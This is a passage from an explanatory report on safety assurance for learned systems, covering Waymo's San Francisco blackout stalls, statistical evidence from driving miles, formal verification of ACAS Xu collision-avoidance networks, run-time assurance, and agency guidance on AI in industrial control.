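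### Why Waymo's cars blocked streets in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company added these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

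Waymo (2026) reported these figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than staff could handle them, and cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m. By 11 p.m. the fleet had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

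The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a third stood in front of the substation where the power cut had begun. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor ended up texting Waymo's chief executive to tell her where cars were blocking the streets.

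Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers. The cars were still on the roads because each one had to park or return to its depot through the same dark junctions.

The assumption that failed was that requests for help would be rare and would come at different times. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, which had more than 2,500 cars according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). (CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection. Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog, and both may have contributed.)

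A rough calculation using some invented numbers shows how quickly such a system jams. Suppose each worker clears one request a minute and each car normally sends one an hour. The staff then receive 42 requests a minute and keep up easily. If a blackout makes 829 of the cars send a request after every ten minutes of driving, demand rises to 111 a minute, less than three times the normal rate, and a queue forms. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stationary that the rest send just 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can clear. By then about 570 cars are stationary at any moment, each for about eight minutes instead of the usual one, including some in districts that still have power.

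The earlier cost formula gave each referral to a fallback a fixed cost $c_f$, but in a fleet $c_f$ rises with the number of other cars that need help at the same time. One stopped taxi delays the drivers behind it, but a hundred can also block the detours. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman makes the same point about thousands of robotaxis stopping. A company cannot discover this problem by testing its fallback on one car at a time.

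Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens queues but gives less protection against a car driving into a junction at the wrong moment. To judge this trade-off, a regulator would need to know how often remote workers had told a car not to go.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret at a January hearing. The company disclosed the number three weeks later, but told the CPUC that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies rehearse with city agencies. Lessons from the blackout, when traffic lights went dark, evidently did not prepare Waymo for holiday crowds.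 ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026, after stalled Waymos added to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations.

### How many miles it takes to show that a failure is rare

Before the October 2023 crash, Cruise had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, by its own count. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rule for failure-free test hours applies to miles too. It follows from a short calculation. If a failure has probability $p$ in each mile and the miles are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

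$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Five million miles without such injuries showed only that they happened less than about once in 1.7 million miles. Cruise's count is also questionable because NHTSA's review of Cruise's data found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods, or one may include cars with safety drivers.

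Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault in the company's collision software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. It would take 300 million miles of driving without such a collision to rule out the lower rate.

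Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does better, its operator would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% either way would take 8.8 billion. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

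These numbers are valid only if every mile is a fair sample of future driving. A software update can introduce a new fault, and earlier miles provide little evidence about it. Miles are also not independent when one cause affects the whole fleet. Waymo had driven over 100 million driverless miles by December 2025, but almost none of them during a blackout of that size. Mathematical proof can supply some of the missing evidence for a few small components, as it does in aircraft collision avoidance. For the rest, companies have to stage rare events in simulation or on closed roads.

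### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Waymo has driven far enough for a useful comparison of its injury rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, is the most detailed. It compares the company's crashes up to January 2025 with police-reported human crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the kinds of road on which Waymo drives. Waymo later extended the comparison on its safety website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025. A separate study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), used liability insurance claims, which come closer to measuring fault.

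| Source | Miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% fewer | Waymo |
| Waymo's website | 127 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 90% fewer | Waymo |
| Waymo's website | 127 million | Crashes with any injury | About 80% fewer | Waymo |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer | Swiss Re and Waymo |

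The first result is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare. The insurance result is based on two injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have produced. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, has a commercial interest in getting such estimates right, but Waymo staff were among the authors.

The average human driver is in one respect an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. To account for older cars, Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars, and the reduction in injury claims barely changed, at 90%. Police also never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, while Waymo must report its own, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. That estimate matters much less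 for serious injuries, which are hard to hide.

Outside researchers have been more sceptical. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University engineer and former adviser to NHTSA, analysed early California data in *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* and found that Waymo and Cruise cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers. Her data included minor bumps and came from a much smaller fleet, which probably explains most of the difference from Waymo's later results. Both findings can be true if the cars get into many small collisions and few serious ones.

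None of this shows that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles and would have a 25% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence.

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. They don't include the 40-minute ambulance delay, or the repeated incidents in Austin in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, which led the company to recall its software in December 2025. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the lower risk of serious crashes. Cruise also reported a good average in April 2023, with about half as many collisions as comparable human drivers over its first million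 driverless miles.

The comparisons also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's 127 million miles were driven before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. But the evidence in Waymo's favour on city-street injuries is strong, and better than the evidence for most of the medical software in the previous two cases.

### Whether waiting for better cars costs lives

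In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and David Groves argue that regulators should not wait for nearly perfect cars. They simulated 500 possible futures and compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives over the long run in every future they examined, and in some it saved over half a million more.

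The direct benefit of slightly safer cars is small. If $D$ is the number of road deaths a year, $m$ the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and $r$ the reduction in risk per mile, then

$$\text{lives saved per year} = D \cdot m \cdot r$$

The US has roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. If driverless cars drove 10% of miles and reduced the risk of death by 10%, they would prevent 400 of those deaths. With a 75% reduction, they would prevent 3,000. In the simulations, deploying early saves more lives largely because the cars improve with experience and a country's cars take decades to replace, so an earlier start brings forward the years in which the share of miles $m$ and the risk reduction $r$ are both large.

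The result depends on the regulator knowing that the cars are 10% safer. The regulator cannot learn that from deaths in advance, because measuring a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, the same policy would cause 400 more deaths a year until someone noticed. Injury data give an answer sooner, but only if fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths. That is likely but unproven for a new kind of driver that makes new kinds of mistakes.

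Cars with safety drivers collect the same experience as driverless ones, and the main drawbacks are wages and slower growth. Koopman believes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one on board could have prevented the dragging. However, automation bias can make safety drivers stop watching the road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

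Another objection is that one bad crash can delay the whole technology. Cruise's collapse supports this up to a point, although the company's concealment of details about its crash did much of the damage, and Waymo kept expanding afterwards. Early deployment may also be unfair, because pedestrians bear some of the risk without having chosen it, and the people it kills are different from those it saves.

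If a fleet already has 80% fewer injury crashes, the case against waiting for proof about deaths is much stronger than if it were barely better than average. Requiring that proof before Waymo may drive on city streets would leave the driving there to human drivers, who are more dangerous, for years. The fleet should still need fresh evidence before it grows or moves onto new kinds of road, and a regulator can approve driving on some roads and in some conditions before others.

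### What regulators require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, writes technical rules that many countries adopt for approving new vehicles. Its Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves on motorways but still have a driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. The forum's working party approved a broader draft for fully driverless systems in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June. Under that draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and submit to audits and tests. It must also monitor its vehicles in service and report what goes wrong. The system must match a competent and careful human driver, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

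The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets nearly the same standard, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. It makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator responsible for vehicles that have no driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to permit small taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Ministers must consult the emergency services likely to be affected before they grant such a permit. San Francisco has been asking California for a stronger version of this requirement.

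Driverless taxis do not need federal approval before deployment in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags and cover little of how software drives. NHTSA requires crash reports and can investigate or seek a recall, so its main powers apply after something has gone wrong. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

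States decide whether driverless taxis may operate, and many require much less than California does. California requires a company to hold permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. The company must also report stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help, though Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. Waymo has also opposed a requirement to publicly disclose every change to its operating domain. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency officials close off an area electronically, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

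California has also begun to restrict individual parts of a domain. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV had ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. In 2023, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit altogether.

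## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. ACAS Xu, a system under development, tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers have compressed its rules into small neural networks and tried to prove mathematically that the networks give sound advice. Mathematical proof is a much stricter standard of evidence than any hospital alarm or driverless taxi has had to meet.

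### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, belongs to a family of systems meant to improve on TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry. Once a second it takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. It then scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone can carry on. The others are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong turns to the left or right, at 3 degrees a second.

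Engineers calculated the scores in advance for a grid of situations and stored them in a table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), this table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Their prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the altitudes match. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

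This is an unusually favourable case for machine learning, because the developers know the right answer at every point of the grid. But a network also produces advice for all the points in between, and there are too many of these to check one by one, as an engineer could in principle do with the entries in a table.

The main benefit of the networks is saving memory, so delaying their use does less harm here than in medicine or driving. The lookup table already exists, and there are other ways to shrink it. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes one that involves no learning. It uses a graph of yes/no tests that can store a table exactly while merging its repeated parts.

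### Why testing is not enough

Aviation's strictest safety level allows about one failure in a billion hours, which by the 3/n rule would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Simulation is much faster than flying, and researchers tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. With imperfect sensors and manoeuvres, about one in 10,000 ended in a near-collision. Even if none had gone wrong, the same rule would have shown only that failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 500,000.

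Running more simulations is easy but solves only part of the problem. Suppose a drone has one close encounter every 100 hours (an invented figure). To meet the billion-hour target, it may fail in at most one encounter in ten million. A computer can simulate 30 million encounters, and a run of that many without a failure would show that the drone meets the target. But the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about how often each kind of encounter happens and how real aircraft and sensors behave, and checking those assumptions requires real flying.

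Simulations can also miss rare failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, in which the aircraft began at different altitudes. They assumed perfect sensors and counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. The average batch contained 0.07 near-collisions, so a tester who ran one batch would have about a 93% chance of finding none.

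### How a solver proves a property

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints. To prove something about a network, engineers first specify a region of inputs and what must be true of the output throughout that region. One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet a second or more.

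The engineers then ask the solver to find a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If the solver finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

To make the search possible, they write the network as constraints. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $b$ and passes on $f=\max(0,b)$, a function known as a ReLU. The sums are linear equations, which computers solve quickly. The ReLU is harder because it has two cases:

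$$\text{on: } b\ge 0,\; f=b \qquad\qquad \text{off: } b\le 0,\; f=0$$

Once the solver fixes each unit as on or off, the remaining problem is linear. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, so it cannot try them all.

A network with two hidden units, taken from Katz and colleagues, shows how a solver avoids this. It has one input $x$ and one output $y$:

$$b_1=x,\qquad b_2=-x,\qquad y=\max(0,b_1)+\max(0,b_2)$$

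Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an $x$ in that range with $y>1$. It first calculates the limits of each unit's output, which are 0 and 1. These limits alone would allow $y$ to be as high as 2, so they don't show whether the property holds.

The solver now splits on whether the first unit is on or off. If it is on, $x$ is at least 0, so $b_2$ cannot be positive and the second unit outputs 0. Then $y=x$, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, $x$ is at most 0, so the second unit outputs $-x$ and $y=-x$, which is also at most 1. So $y$ cannot exceed 1, and the property is proved. Fixing the state of one unit also fixed the state of the other, and the same effect makes larger networks manageable.

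Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, can refute the false claim that $y$ stays below 0.5 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and repairs whatever violates a constraint. A counterexample needs $y$ to be at least 0.5, so the solver sets $y$ to 0.5. The first unit must then output 0.5, which requires $b_1=0.5$ and hence $x=0.5$. That makes $b_2=-0.5$, so the second unit outputs 0, and every constraint holds. The solver has found the counterexample $x=0.5$ without splitting.

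On the real networks, Reluplex split on a unit only after five attempts to repair it, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. This made it much faster than general-purpose solvers. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, the best of five such solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### What Reluplex found

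Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on most of the networks and others on just one.

| Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
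| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| A particular advisory throughout a given region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in altitude | 1 | No answer | – |
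| Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after a "weak left", if the aircraft are far apart in altitude | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The last result exposed a real fault, because the network's answer differed from that of the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The proofs are also impressive, because no number of simulated encounters could have shown that a network never gives a certain answer anywhere in a region.

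### What a proof leaves open

The second property in the table was false for 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers had not allowed for this when they wrote the property. Writing a correct property is hard even for tiny networks. Katz and colleagues say that their two-unit example always returns its input, but their equations give an output of 0.5 for an input of −0.5.

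A more serious problem is that each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, while a collision results from a series of advisories and the way the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran set out to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to check. Then they worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

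Bak and Tran searched for cases in which the collision avoidance system itself causes a near-collision, and the search usually found one in less than a minute. When they replayed such cases on the original networks, without the rounding used in the search, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone had already moved out of its path, but the system turned the drone back into the intruder's path. Simulation studies usually compare the number of near-collisions with and without a system, so they can give a good score to a system that causes some near-collisions.

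Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (roughly 680 to 820 mph), which few drones can reach. Just below that range, at 964 feet a second, they found another near-collision with the original networks. An operating domain limited to conditions where a proof holds may therefore be too narrow to be useful.

Proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. Katz and colleagues partly addressed this by showing, for five arbitrarily chosen inputs, that small enough errors could not change the advisory. They could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only on small networks.

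Another gap is that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Reluplex also rounds, and it checks and corrects the accumulated error, but its developers say that this does not guarantee a correct answer. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a rounding difference between the solver and the aircraft's computer could change which one the network recommends.

### The size of network that tools can handle

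Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties within the limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

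The number of competitors has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams in 2025, and the 2026 competition had thirteen tools. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool settled 94% of the questions in the main part, although the competitors had chosen those benchmarks by vote.

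| Network | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, so proving them gives a far weaker guarantee than one covering a large region of inputs. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are much harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than the ReLU. The transformers in the competition are deliberately tiny, and the largest language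 models have over a million times as many parameters.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties for faulty answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner with one, received penalties for wrong answers or for failing to supply a valid counterexample.

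A regulator who accepts a proof must therefore also trust the program that produced it. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties in the main part, but its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check. The checking program can be much simpler than the solver, so people could inspect it thoroughly.

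Bak and Tran's rounding lets a tester check a network regardless of its size or design. Rounding leaves a large but finite set of possible inputs, and the tester can run the network on every one. This is practical for the five numbers that each ACAS Xu network takes in, but not for an image with thousands of pixel values.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Another approach is to limit the harm an unproven network can do. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks each command from the learned controller and hands over to a simpler, trusted one when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

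*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switching rule, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{command used}=\begin{cases}\text{learned command} & \text{if it leads to a state in } S\\ \text{trusted command} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is a set of safe states, and the safety guarantee depends on how engineers choose it. From every state in $S$, the trusted controller must be able to keep the aircraft safe from then on; it isn't enough that the aircraft has not yet hit anything. If this condition holds, a learned command can never take the aircraft to a state where the trusted controller can't keep it safe, because the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another state in $S$.

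Suppose a hypothetical drone is flying towards a building at 20 metres a second. Its trusted controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2/(2\times 4)=50$ metres to stop. A monitor that checks once a second can let the learned controller hold that speed for another second only if the building is at least 70 metres away. A monitor that only predicted whether the drone would hit the building within the next second would wait until the drone was 20 metres away, much too late to stop.

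These guarantees depend on the physics as well as the software. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 67 metres to stop, and a handover at 50 metres ends in a crash. The trusted controller must therefore work in the worst conditions the drone may fly in, with the real delays and sensor errors. The monitor and the switch need the same level of assurance as the trusted controller, because it can't prevent a crash if they fail to activate it.

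Engineers can also have the computer check the backup during flight instead of proving in advance that it is safe from every state. Before accepting each learned command, the computer calculates the complete path the backup would follow afterward and checks that the path is safe. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The calculation has to finish in time and correctly predict where everything will be.

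Most fixed-wing drones cannot stop in mid-air, and no controller can guarantee an escape from a faster intruder that steers towards the drone. Any guarantee therefore has to include assumptions about what the intruder will do. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range and still could not get away, so a backup that took over later would not have helped. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the drone can turn earlier.

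A cautious monitor may also override the learned controller so often that there is little point in having the controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such monitors check for immediate dangers like collisions but don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For a drone, a long series of safe detours could use up the battery it needs to get home.

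### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept that machine learning needs new assurance methods. The FAA's page *Technical Discipline* states that the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. An earlier FAA document, *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, explains that existing software practices have no requirements for the part of a system that comes from data.

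EASA has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) calls the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation. The proposal contains detailed specifications and acceptable ways of meeting them, and covers technical assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work with one as a team (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

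The 2025 proposal covers models that learn from data, with or without labelled answers. It defers knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA has begun to address some of these gaps in a separate concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The paper's proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and systems based on explicit symbols and rules, and explores Level 3, which is for more autonomous systems.

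The ACAS Xu networks learned from the table's scores, so the 2025 proposal covers the technique. Whether it also covers how the networks are used probably depends on who carries out their advice. Suggesting a turn to a remote pilot is the kind of assistance Level 1 describes, while a drone that turns by itself, with nobody able to object, looks more like Level 3.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes it as placing responsibility on the system's designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself". The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe than it was at approval. The distinction also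 matters for proofs, because a proof covers only the parameters the solver examined, and further learning changes them.

The FAA also wants applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early in development. Unmanned Airspace reported in 2024 that the agency expected to issue a policy statement on this by the end of that year and would be directly involved in AI projects because they are new or unusual. This lets the agency adapt its requirements to each system, but developers cannot look up in advance how much proof, testing or backup will be enough.

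## Advice from nine agencies on AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the computing that runs physical equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. Sensors measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, and small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Operators supervise the process from a control room, and the company's office network forms a layer above these systems. Mistakes in operational technology can injure people. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 that interference with such controllers could cause safety incidents, equipment damage and knock-on failures in connected systems.

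Industrial plants have long had the kind of trusted backup that engineers now want to pair with neural networks in drones. If the pressure in a boiler passes a limit, a separate, much simpler device cuts off the fuel, whatever the main controller is doing. An operator who adds a learned model must decide how much of this equipment the model may influence.

Nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited it as the joint guidance on the subject.

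### What the agencies recommend

The agencies advise operators to first ask whether an established method would meet their needs. In its announcement, NSA (2025) advised adopting AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. If AI still looks best, operators should test it on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a performance or safety limit that the model's outputs must meet. They should also build failsafes that let AI systems "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures.

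CSET would accept either robustness or graceful failure, but CISA and its partners want operators both to test the system and to prepare for its failure. The agencies' advice is stricter as written, though operators decide how much testing is enough.

The agencies expect predictive models to work close to the machinery and language models to work mostly in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Because language models can make things up, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of an AI security company, gives the example of a water treatment plant where a language model misreads odd sensor values and recommends a change that alters the chemical dosing. This can happen without any attacker and with every security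 control working. (One sentence of her article drops the "not" from the agencies' advice, but she quotes it correctly in the next paragraph.)

### The generator example

CISA and its partners illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company lists what it needs, including past sensor readings and maintenance records. Collecting the data may not push network use above 80% of capacity, and false alarms must be "rare" and give operators enough context to act on. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and the equipment's overall effectiveness rises by 10%.

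The example gives a number for the network limit but not for the limit on false alarms. If the company has 20 generators, the model checks each one daily, and 1% of checks produce a false alarm, there will be 73 false alarms a year, even though an engineer might call that rate rare. Elsewhere the agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, a comparison on which the sepsis alarm did badly, but they don't include this step in their example.

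The example covers only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. It omits silent failures, in which the model classifies a generator as healthy and the generator then breaks down. These failures do less damage if the company keeps its old maintenance schedule. Suppose that 10 faults develop each year, that scheduled overhauls catch seven of them in time, and that the model would catch 60% of any set of faults (all invented figures). If the model works alongside the schedule, it catches 60% of the three faults that the overhauls miss, and breakdowns drop from 3 a year to 1.2. If it replaces the schedule, breakdowns rise to 4. A manager told to cut maintenance costs by 15% may still be tempted to replace the schedule, because skipping overhauls saves money immediately.

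### A maintenance system that fails gracefully

The agencies also describe how to monitor a predictive maintenance system, and their recommendations can be combined into a design for such a system on the generator. The plant sends copies of its sensor readings to a separate computer, where the model runs. The model has read-only access, so it cannot change any settings. It can affect the machinery only if a person accepts its recommendation and orders the work through the plant's usual procedure.

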